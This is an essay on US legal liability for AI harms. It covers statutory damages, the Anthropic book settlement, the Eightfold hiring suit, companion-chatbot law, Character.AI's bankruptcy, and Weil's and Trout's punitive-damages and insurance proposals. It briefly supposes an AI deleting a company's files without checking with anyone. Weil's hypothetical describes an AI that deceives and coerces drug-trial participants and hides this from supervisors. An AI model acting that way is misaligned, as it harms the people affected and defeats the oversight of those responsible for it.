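The study covered only accidents, and no participant had to decide whether to award punitive damages. Their explanations still suggest a problem for plaintiffs seeking punitive damages. One participant assigned 65 percent of the fault to an AI that had deleted a company's files, reasoning that it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the developer separately. A juror who thinks this way would be unlikely to find that the developer's executives had consciously disregarded a danger.

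## Fixed damages and lawyers' fees in cases about AI

A plaintiff seeking punitive damages from an AI developer usually has to prove what the developer's managers knew. Fixed damages can be easier to win because a law can also award them for careless violations, and making the defendant pay a winning plaintiff's lawyers can make even a $1,000 claim practical to bring. But a court can calculate total fixed damages only if it knows who the victims are and what counts as one violation.

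### What there is to count

Some AI harms meet both conditions much better than others.

| Harm | Identifiable victim | Countable violation |
|---|---|---|
| A screening tool reports a stranger's conviction under an applicant's name | Yes | Yes, one false report |
| A hiring tool gives a job applicant a low score | Yes, though the applicant may never learn of it | Only if the law requires a specific step, such as a notice |
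| A chatbot encourages a 14-year-old to harm himself | Yes | Unclear |
| A criminal uses an AI model to attack 300 companies | Yes | Unclear: one release of a model or 300 attacks |
| A model's safeguards fail for a week, but nobody misuses it | No | Perhaps |

The Fair Credit Reporting Act already covers false reports. An unfairly low score is harder to challenge, because a rejected applicant can rarely prove that a 2 out of 5 should have been a 4. Proving that the company never sent a legally required notice is much easier. Fixed damages therefore suit missing notices better than unfair scores, even if the score caused the harm.

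A teenager might exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot. A court could count each harmful message, each conversation, or the one missing safeguard that allowed them all as a violation, and the largest possible total in fixed damages could be thousands of times the smallest.

Fixed damages are of little use to companies hit by a cyberattack. If the attack costs 300 companies an average of $500,000 each, a developer that owed $1,000 per company would pay $300,000 for $150 million of harm. Companies with losses that large can usually prove them and afford a lawyer.

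The near miss has no victim, so it produces no fixed damages, even if it could easily have killed thousands of people.

### Half a million pirated books

Copyright law shows how large a fixed sum can become in a case about AI. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for downloading pirated books from two online libraries. Judge William Alsup had ruled that AI companies may train models on books they bought legally, but he did not extend this to pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). The remaining dispute was over how Anthropic got the books, and unauthorized copying is a familiar violation whose instances a court can count.

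Copyright owners can choose fixed damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the violation was willful. *Dissecting Judicial Reasoning in U.S. Copyright Damage Awards* (Lo and Lu, 2025) shows that judges apply this range inconsistently. One judge weighed the infringer's savings, the owner's lost revenue and the need for deterrence, while another treated the infringer's intent as "the foremost consideration".

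The class covered 482,460 works, so the possible total varied enormously.

| Amount per work | Total |
|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| About $3,100 (settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (willful maximum) | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) calls the authors' claims about downloading strong but not certain to succeed, and notes that a verdict of several billion dollars might have violated due process. The settlement is about four times the ordinary minimum but only 2 percent of the willful maximum. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed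 the approval.

The class was limited to works that were easy to count. The pirate libraries held millions of files, but a book qualified only if it had a standard identification number and its owner had registered the copyright in time. Owners of other books keep their claims, but without timely registration they generally can't get fixed damages. The records made it easy to find the owners of the listed works, and by April 2026 those owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works.

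The lawyers' fees came out of the settlement. The lawyers first asked for $300 million, then $187.5 million, and the judge awarded $101.6 million. That is about $2,950 an hour, counting work they have yet to do, or 3.75 times their normal rates. The judge allowed the higher rate partly because the case was novel and the lawyers might have earned nothing. Courts generally add no such bonus when they order the losing side to pay the winner's fees, so a large class settlement can pay lawyers more for taking a risky AI case.

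The incentive to avoid a repeat is strong. If a book costs $30 to buy and scan, Anthropic could have obtained all 482,460 works legally for about $14.5 million, or about 1 percent of the settlement. A company can also tell whether it is downloading from a pirate library. Other developers can make the same cost comparison even though, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out, the deal sets no precedent.

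The case's effect on Anthropic's conduct is less clear. The company must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them. It says it never used those two collections to train a model it released commercially. Some authors wanted the company to delete models, credit its sources or stop training on scanned books, but the judge found that these requests went beyond the settlement. Authors can still sue over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onward, and over what its models write.

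### Hiring scores as consumer reports

A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software, tests whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act already covers some AI systems. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued in January 2026. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from their applications and outside sources, then scores each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. Employers often look only at applicants with high scores.

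In July 2025 Bhaumik applied to Microsoft for a job managing programs on responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. According to the complaint, she had no chance to see or correct what Eightfold had told Microsoft about her.

Besides credit histories, the Act's definition of a consumer report includes information about a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" that a company supplies for hiring decisions. If Eightfold's scores meet this definition, Eightfold has the same duties as a background-check company. For example, it must have employers certify that they will get an applicant's permission and show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it.

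The federal claims rest on steps like these, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that any score was wrong. Violations are also easy to count, because Eightfold either had the employer's certification when it supplied a score or it didn't. The plaintiffs want statutory damages, punitive damages and legal fees.

The proposed class in the Eightfold case includes only people in the United States who applied for jobs through Eightfold's tools within the time limit for suing. If there were a million of them, damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation would total $100 million to $1 billion before punitive damages. National Law Review presents the per-violation range alongside Eightfold's billion profiles, which would imply at least $100 billion if every profile counted.

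In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarizes the company's argument that the Act does not cover software that analyzes information applicants provide when the analysis is for an employer's internal use. Eightfold says its platform uses only data that applicants share or its customers supply.

The outcome may depend on where the data comes from. The complaint quotes Eightfold's marketing, which mentions public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said a company could fall under the Act if it scored applicants using data from sources other than the employer receiving the score, including other employers. Under that reading, the Act could cover Eightfold even if all its data came from its customers, provided it used one customer's data to score applicants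 for another.

The plaintiffs also cite the 2024 guidance as evidence that Eightfold acted willfully. But the Bureau rescinded it in 2025, according to Built In, and Bhaumik's two named applications to Microsoft date from July and December of that year. Eightfold can argue that by then no official guidance contradicted its reading of the law, and no appeals court seems to have decided the question. If its reading is reasonable, *Safeco* would spare it statutory and punitive damages. To avoid that result, the complaint alleges that nothing shows Eightfold considered at the time whether its conduct was lawful. That allegation would help in a court that follows *Milbourne*, but not in one that follows *Shimon*.

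TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the question instead of judges applying a decades-old law. This is a better argument against punishing Eightfold than against applying the Act. Congress wrote a broad definition that doesn't depend on technology, and in 1970 its members already worried about computers making people unemployable. But a software company may not have realized that the definition covered its product.

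The case moved from a California state court to federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled on Eightfold's motion as of early December 2026.

Rejected applicants can also sue for discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff accuses another hiring software company of screening out people over 40. In June 2026 a federal judge let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The Workday plaintiffs have to show that the software treated a group of people worse, while the applicants suing Eightfold only have to show that the company skipped a required step. That makes the Eightfold suit easier to prove, but a company could fix the violation by collecting certifications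 and keep using a biased score.

### A thousand dollars for a harmful chatbot

California's SB 243 comes closer to the credit reporting model. As enacted in 2025, it lets a person injured by a violation recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, without proving that the violation was willful. The law doesn't provide punitive damages, but it leaves other claims intact, so a family can still seek punitive damages in a tort suit.

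SB 243 applies to companies that offer the public companion chatbots, which are meant to meet a user's social needs. These companies must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring suicidal users to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

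Courts can easily check whether a company gave the reminders, but counting violations is harder. Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a chatbot for six hours a day for 30 days and never gets a reminder. The company has missed two reminders a day, or 60 in all. It owes $60,000 if each missed reminder is a violation and $1,000 if the whole month is one violation, and the law doesn't specify which count is right.

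The teenager must also have suffered an injury because of the violation. A missing reminder isn't enough by itself, and the company will argue that the teenager would have ignored one anyway. The injury requirement should prevent a repeat of the suits over harmless dates on card receipts. It also makes a large class action much harder, because a lawyer must prove each user's injury separately.

A fixed award of $1,000 is irrelevant to a family whose child has died, because their actual loss is so much greater. It matters more to a teenager who spent weeks in distress but has no medical bills. A lawyer might take the teenager's case if a losing defendant had to pay the plaintiff's legal fees, although proving what caused the distress could still cost many times the award.

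The duties toward minors also give a company a reason not to learn its users' ages, because the duties apply only if it knows that a user is a minor. A law could avoid this by requiring a reasonable age check, though users would lose some privacy.

New York also requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they aren't human, but only the state's attorney general can enforce its law, so a teenager there can't recover the fixed sum or legal fees under it.

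### Which AI disputes reach federal court

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, examined which disputes over AI produce written opinions from federal judges. They searched a government database for opinions that used "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages, found 727 from 2006 to April 2026, and kept the 559 in which AI was central. They developed categories by reading small batches of cases, then had GPT-5 sort the rest. In a check of 50 opinions, its choices agreed closely with those of human readers.

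| Topic | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in legal proceedings | 217 |
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection, including misleading investors | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct | 38 |
| Discrimination and fairness | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

Most of the 217 opinions in the first row concern court filings written with AI. Of the other 342, 135 concern intellectual property and 38 concern harmful conduct. Some of these 38 have little to do with safety, such as a claim that a company used an AI service without paying for it.

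The study doesn't cover state courts, where many of the lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots are. It also misses cases that settled before a judge wrote an opinion, and opinions that say "algorithm" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its figures count opinions rather than lawsuits, and one lawsuit can produce several opinions.

Yu and Hutson also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. About a quarter of its incidents involve safety failures and limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart in the opinions. This is partly because the database sorts incidents by what went wrong, while courts sort cases by legal claim. A crash caused by faulty software might be a safety failure in the database and a negligence case in court.

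Their more useful finding is that plaintiffs often sue over earlier steps, such as data collection or advertising, where the law offers clearer claims or statutory damages. For example, plaintiffs have repeatedly sued over facial recognition under Illinois's biometric privacy law. This suggests that fixed sums affect which AI harms people sue over, as well as how much companies pay.

### Claims that end early

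Many AI claims end before a court decides whether anyone did something wrong. Yu and Hutson describe standing and arbitration as recurring obstacles but don't count how often either ended a case.

The standing rule keeps most near misses out of federal court, but it may be less of a problem in the cases above. Copyright owners have a recognized property right. Eightfold allegedly sent its scores to employers, much as TransUnion sent some of its false alerts to lenders. The plaintiffs also describe the scoring as an invasion of privacy, an injury that courts have long recognized. If the federal judge still finds no injury, the case would probably go back to state court instead of ending.

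Arbitration can weaken fixed damages even more. Many companies' terms of service require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator and give up class actions. Suppose an AI company owes each of 10 million users $500. In a class action, it would owe $5 billion. If users must bring separate claims, and only 1,000 of them do and win $500 each plus $10,000 in legal fees, the company pays $10.5 million, about 0.2 percent of that.

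An arbitration clause generally affects only people who agreed to it. The authors who sued Anthropic had no contract that gave up their right to sue over pirated copies. A company hacked with the help of a chatbot, or a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, usually has no contract with the developer either. Minors can often cancel contracts, though courts don't always let them escape an arbitration clause. A state that created fixed damages for AI harms could not simply ban these clauses for adult users, because federal law protects arbitration agreements, but Congress could make an exception.

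Plaintiffs also need evidence of what the AI system did. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. The people affected succeeded in one of the 11 resolved cases where they had no access to evidence about the system, and in 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access.

Those figures greatly exaggerate the value of access. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and lawyers are more likely to pursue strong ones. Stewart also counted a case as having partial access if the plaintiff could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and plaintiffs who can do that probably have better cases to begin with. The finding still suggests that simple duties have an advantage, because someone who sues over a missing notice doesn't need to know how the model works.

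In six of Stewart's cases, plaintiffs had full access and still lost. All six were against online platforms that relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot company has a weaker claim to this protection because its own model writes the answers.

### Exposure at 10,000 and 10 million users

If Congress copied the Fair Credit Reporting Act's fixed damages into an AI law, a developer that willfully broke a safety rule would owe each affected user $100 to $1,000, with no cap on the total in a class action.

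| | 10,000 users | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| $100 each | $1 million | $1 billion |
| $1,000 each | $10 million | $10 billion |
| $1,000 each, plus punitive damages at 4 to 1 | $50 million | $50 billion |

These amounts depend on how many people used the product, which is a poor measure of how dangerous it was. Suppose a company deliberately leaves out a required notice that its chatbot isn't human. Ten million people use it, and the average harm is 10 cents. The total harm is $1 million, but the company owes at least $1 billion in fixed damages. Another company knowingly releases a medical chatbot that recommends dangerous doses to 10,000 people, 20 of whom die. If we value each death at $10 million, the harm is $200 million, but the fixed damages are at most $10 million.

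If victims can choose actual damages instead, as they can under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and SB 243, the second company may still have to pay for most of the deaths. But the penalty for the missing notice would remain excessive.

Such a penalty could lead a company to withdraw a useful feature. Suppose a feature earns its developer $20 million a year and is worth another $50 million to users. Each year there is a 3 percent chance that a court will find a willful violation of the notice rule and award the $1 billion minimum. The expected liability is $30 million a year, so the developer drops the feature, even though the expected harm was only $30,000.

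The willfulness requirement reduces this risk if the rule is clear. A cap on total damages in class actions would also help, although $500,000 would be far too low for a company with 10 million users.

Congress could also set different sums for different violations, such as $5 for a missing notice and $5,000 for knowingly switching off a safeguard against suicide. The top of the Fair Credit Reporting Act's range is only ten times the bottom, but the harms from AI products vary far more. Copyright law's maximum is 200 times its ordinary minimum, which lets courts distinguish between minor and serious violations. A wider range also makes awards less certain, as the spread of possible outcomes in Anthropic's case shows.

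### Small and open-weight developers

A sum per user burdens small developers less than a single large fine, because they usually have fewer users, but it can still ruin them. A startup with 10,000 users and $500,000 in assets could not pay even the $1 million minimum. Capping damages at 1 percent of net worth would reduce its liability to $5,000, which might be too little to make it careful.

Free products are a particular problem because they can have millions of users and almost no revenue. Some developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer usually can't tell how many people use the copies, and it can't restore a safeguard that someone else removes. If 1,000 companies built products on one such model and each had 10,000 users, the developer could owe at least $1 billion to people it had never dealt with.

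A developer facing that risk might stop releasing its models openly. That would prevent some misuse, since a criminal can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. It would also keep the models from researchers and small companies that would use them safely.

The law could divide liability by making the deployer, the company that puts the model to use, owe the fixed sum for breaching duties toward users, such as notices and crisis referrals. The deployer knows how many users it has and can change the product. SB 243 already works roughly this way. The developer would still be liable for its own violations, such as releasing a model without a required safety test. Skipping the test is a single decision however many people later use the model, so a penalty based on expected harm would fit better than a sum per user.

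This arrangement is weakest when the deployer is anonymous or abroad, or when people run the model on their own computers, because anyone harmed then has a claim to a fixed sum but nobody to collect it from.

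## AI harms too large or too rare for this kind of liability

If an AI system causes harm far larger than everything its developer owns, the victims can be unable to collect most of their damages, even when the developer is well known. This leaves them in much the same position as people harmed by an anonymous company's chatbot, who have nobody to collect from.

Credit reporting harms are rarely too large or too rare for this kind of liability, because a false report usually costs one person a modest sum and the same mistake happens many times. An early lawsuit can put the company on notice and help later victims prove a willful violation, as Sandra Cortez's case against TransUnion helped Sergio Ramirez. TransUnion could also easily afford the settlement that followed.

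If an AI model helped terrorists release a virus that killed a million people, the developer could say it had no warning, because no court has ruled on a smaller version of the mistake. At $10 million per death, the harm would be $10 trillion, which is more than any company could pay, and if the virus killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue.

### Harms larger than the company

A defendant is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes, and further liability doesn't deter it. For example, a company worth $10 billion might have a product with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster.

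| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm to everyone | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | $100 million |

The company loses everything in the last two cases, so it treats them alike. It would spend up to $100 million to remove either risk, although removing the larger one is worth $20 billion to society. It would spend nothing on a safeguard that reduced the harm from $2 trillion to $20 billion. Weil likewise argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

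Punitive damages make no difference in those two cases, because compensation alone exceeds what the company is worth. They could at most double the expected cost of the $5 billion disaster.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little a developer may have left when its victims sue. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In 2026 it agreed to settle five lawsuits, including Megan Garcia's, and on October 12 it filed for bankruptcy (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). It reported assets of $50 million to $100 million (CNN story in Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026) and had more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*).

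The lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. These figures are from the executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media and repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

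In the bankruptcy auction, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a license to some of the company's intellectual property (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, and a court hearing is still to come, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

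The two bids total about $52 million, close to what the company already owed. The platform has 21 million user accounts, so fixed damages of $100 per account would come to $2.1 billion, about 40 times the bids. A plaintiff with a punitive award would probably collect nothing, because US bankruptcy law generally puts punitive damages behind other creditors' claims in a liquidation.

Lawsuits seem to have influenced Character.AI before it ran out of money. After families began suing, it added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Senators were also investigating the company, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason for these changes.

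The largest developers have far more to lose than small ones, whose assets a few lawsuits can exceed. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's first day of stock market trading in November 2026 valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. A $20 billion judgment would be about 1 percent of that, and it would take a catastrophe to exceed the whole amount. At $10 million per death, $1.75 trillion would cover only 175,000 deaths, and fewer once the company's shares fell after the disaster.

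### Charging for catastrophes that didn't happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way to make developers pay for such risks. He starts from the premise that a developer keeps much of the profit from a risky release while other people bear most of the danger.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes a company considering a release that has a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The expected profit is $50 billion. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today and value each life at $10 million, the expected harm is $80 billion, so the release is a bad bet for the world. But if the company is worth $10 billion, a one in a million chance of losing everything is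 an expected loss of only $10,000.

Weil prefers strict liability to negligence, under which the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. That will often be difficult with advanced AI. Courts also define negligence narrowly. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, in an AI case, the court would probably not ask whether the developer should have released the model at all.

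Strict liability already applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil argues that courts could add advanced AI to the list without a radical change in the law, though he doesn't expect them to do so by default.

Under compulsory insurance, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer would have to buy that much coverage or raise enough money from investors to pay for the harm. Managers who dismissed the danger would still have to convince an insurer. But as Weil understands it, policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, enough to pay for about 1,000 deaths.

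For harms too large to insure, Weil would use punitive damages in smaller cases that suggest something much worse could have happened. He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

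Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. CP is the plaintiff's compensation and CT is the expected compensation for everyone the system harms, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share. In the drug trial, N is $2 billion and each plaintiff's share is 1 percent, so multiplying them gives $20 million per plaintiff.

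The last fraction increases the award for people whose injuries are closely related to the catastrophe. EP measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer prevents injuries like the plaintiff's, and EA is the average EP for all injuries. Suppose deception harmed half of the participants and ordinary dosing errors harmed the rest. If halving the deception would halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1 for the first group. If halving the dosing errors would reduce the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2 for the second. EA is then 0.6, so the total is still $2 billion, but each person in the first group gets about $33 million and each person in the second gets about $7 million.

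In the drug trial example, the developer pays the right amount only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If its chance was one in ten, a $2 billion award costs the developer an average of $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. The formula can correct for this because CT is an expected amount. A one in ten chance of $10 million in injuries makes CT $1 million, so each plaintiff would get $200 million. But the total would then be $20 billion, which would bankrupt many developers.

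Weil's scheme therefore needs near misses to be much more common than catastrophes. He estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If that amount is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion, or a million deaths. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion, or 10,000 deaths.

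The Fair Credit Reporting Act reserves punitive damages for willful violations, but Weil would impose them on a developer for creating a danger even if it broke no rule and nobody at the company was malicious or reckless. The amount would depend on the risk that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated before release, which partly protects the developer from being judged in hindsight. Weil also suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety fund, since the plaintiffs would already have been compensated.

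### Objections to Weil's proposal

The $2 billion award in the drug trial is 200 times the compensation. Courts usually apply a constitutional limit of about nine times the compensation, so the participants together could receive at most $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5 percent of that award. The Supreme Court allows judges to consider harm that could have happened, but only to the plaintiff, and almost no one at risk in a catastrophe would be a plaintiff.

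Weil replies that developers could learn of the liability in advance from a statute, which might satisfy the Court's concern about fair notice. This answers the objection that careful companies don't deserve punishment better than it answers the problem of the ratio. Weil doesn't expect judges to make the change themselves, and notes that they haven't adopted Polinsky and Shavell's formula either. Legislatures could act, but he says they almost always reduce liability when they change the rules.

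Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, raises a second group of objections. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout expects courts' estimates of catastrophic risk to be ad hoc and to vary widely. If one expert puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at one in 10,000 and another at one in a million, the first estimate implies punitive damages of $1 billion and the second $10 million. A jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

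Weil would give the jury evidence from tests of the model. For each type of catastrophe, testers would estimate the chance that the model could cause it and the chance that it would do so if it could. He also points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks before they can learn anything about the system from an accident.

This reply is only partly convincing, because regulators can often manage with a much rougher estimate than a jury, which has to choose an amount of damages. If a $5 million test would remove the risk, requiring it is worthwhile no matter which of the two experts is right.

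Trout also argues that punitive damages would send developers a noisy signal, and that they might find hiring good lawyers a less risky investment than improving safety. Weil answers that juries don't have to be accurate as long as their errors average out, because developers respond to the award they expect. But this works only if developers can pay the highest awards. If the right award is $10 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $1 billion or $19 billion, a company worth $10 billion pays an average of only $5.5 billion.

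A fixed formula would reduce the noise. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one in which damages rise with the number of listed danger signs that apply to the system. Weil finds that formula arbitrary, partly because it gives every sign equal weight, but he would accept a better one in a statute.

Weil worries that companies might eliminate the near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A developer could train a system not to deceive trial participants without changing how it behaves when more is at stake. Under his formula, if the developer prevents half of the small injuries and the catastrophic risk stays the same, the remaining plaintiffs share the same $2 billion, but if it prevents all of them, there are no plaintiffs and it pays nothing. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to approve AI systems in advance, as they do new drugs.

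Liability can't address some other risks either. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) mentions harm caused by foreign developers with few assets where the injuries occur, harm caused by government agencies that courts can't easily hold liable, and harms such as election interference that rarely give anyone a claim.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that even if strict liability makes AI safer, it could leave the people it protects worse off if insuring against injury costs them more than the extra safety is worth. This objection seems stronger for a product's customers, who may pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices, than for strangers killed in a pandemic.

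### Whether companies can insure against punitive damages

Weil's plan works much better if insurers can cover punitive damages, and states disagree about whether to allow this. California and New York generally forbid it because the punishment is supposed to fall on the wrongdoer. In *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999), California's highest court declined to require an insurer to cover a punitive award, even though the insured company alleged that the insurer had unreasonably refused to settle. Delaware's highest court has allowed such insurance since 1986.

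Insurance's effect on deterrence depends on how insurers set their prices. If a company has a 1 percent chance each year of a $2 billion punitive award, insurance against it would cost at least $20 million a year. A $5 million safety test that halves the chance would be worth running if the insurer checks for the test and reduces the premium by $10 million. If the insurer charges the same price either way, the company saves $5 million by skipping the test.

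A ban on insuring punitive damages avoids that problem but leaves the company judgment-proof. The company can pay the award only up to what it owns, and no insurer has a reason to check how carefully it manages the risk of damages beyond that amount. In the drug trial, insurance that covered only compensation would pay $10 million of the $2.01 billion total. A startup worth $100 million would go bankrupt, and most of the charge for the catastrophic risk would go unpaid.

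Banning insurance for punitive damages makes sense for a credit bureau that willfully breaks the law, because the bureau can avoid the punishment by obeying a clear rule and can usually afford to pay if it doesn't. A legislature that adopted Weil's plan, however, should probably allow such insurance. The usual argument against it is also weaker under that plan, because the award charges the developer for creating danger, and the developer may have done nothing wrong.

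### Paying before the disaster

Trout would instead collect the money in advance. Anyone training an AI model above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each run, and the government would cover disasters too large for private insurers. If a model had a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $2 billion. That is the same as the total punitive damages in Weil's example, but the developer would pay it even if nobody was ever hurt.

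The fee would depend on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. The government could also leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Developers could see from the questions which risks to reduce to lower their fees, and the government could spend the fees on safety research.

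A fee that doesn't closely track risk does little for safety. Trout notes that the US government charged nuclear plants for a similar guarantee based on their maximum power output, so an operator couldn't lower its fee by running the same plant more carefully.

Weil's objection to taxing AI risk also applies to Trout's fee. Weil doubts that anyone can tell how dangerous a system is before its release, and thinks an accident would reveal much more. A survey can combine what experts know, but it would miss a danger that none of them has noticed. The fee has the advantage of not depending on a near miss. It could even discourage risks of human extinction, although Trout acknowledges that the government could not pay for extinction either.

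### The nuclear model

For disasters that are very large but still insurable, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes liability rules closer to those for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of carelessness, up to a fixed limit, and would have to carry insurance.

Because bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, a legal limit on liability can strengthen the incentive to be careful if the company must insure up to that limit. Without insurance, the company in the table above had an expected cost of $100 million from a 1 percent chance of a $2 trillion disaster. If the law required it to insure against $50 billion of liability, a fair premium would be $500 million. The company would then have five times as much reason to reduce the risk, provided the premium fell with the risk. But $500 million is only a fortieth of the $20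 billion expected harm, and insurers would probably have to pool their money to offer that much coverage.

Trout expects insurers to inspect developers and pay for safety research, as nuclear insurers do. Members of one nuclear insurer must also join an industry safety institute. The institute once told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings the utility had ignored, and the utility's two top executives were fired as a result.

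Trout (2025) is more cautious in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, because insurance can make companies less careful when someone else pays for their accidents, and insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers. Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks and encouraging a single specialized insurer, ideally one that the major developers own together. Under this proposal, a developer could not meet the requirement just by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the article.

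Compulsory insurance would still depend on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticize a state report for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. A developer that nobody can successfully sue has no liability to insure against, so its premium would be close to zero however dangerous its models were.

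Weil opposes the nuclear model's limit on liability because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses. He thinks the limit was more acceptable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a power plant safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe.

### Regulation first

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in a Lawfare article, which Weil rebutted, that tort law should have a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms or keep up with the technology, and worried that irrational developers would go ahead despite the risk of liability.

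Weil answers that legislatures could settle the liability rules early and that insurers would restrain overconfident developers. He also argues that regulators know less about AI than the developers do.

The case for putting regulation first is stronger for rare and enormous harms. A rule that a developer must pass a safety test before releasing a model applies even if the developer could never pay for a disaster, and it doesn't depend on a near miss happening first. The current safety statutes in California and New York don't impose such a rule. Weil's approach works better for dangers that no regulator has thought of, as long as they cause smaller accidents first.

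The two approaches can also work together. Weil would accept regulation if the law stated that following the rules doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. He also suggests that a licensing agency could set how much insurance each model needs, so a developer could release a risky model only if an insurer would cover it at a price the developer could afford.
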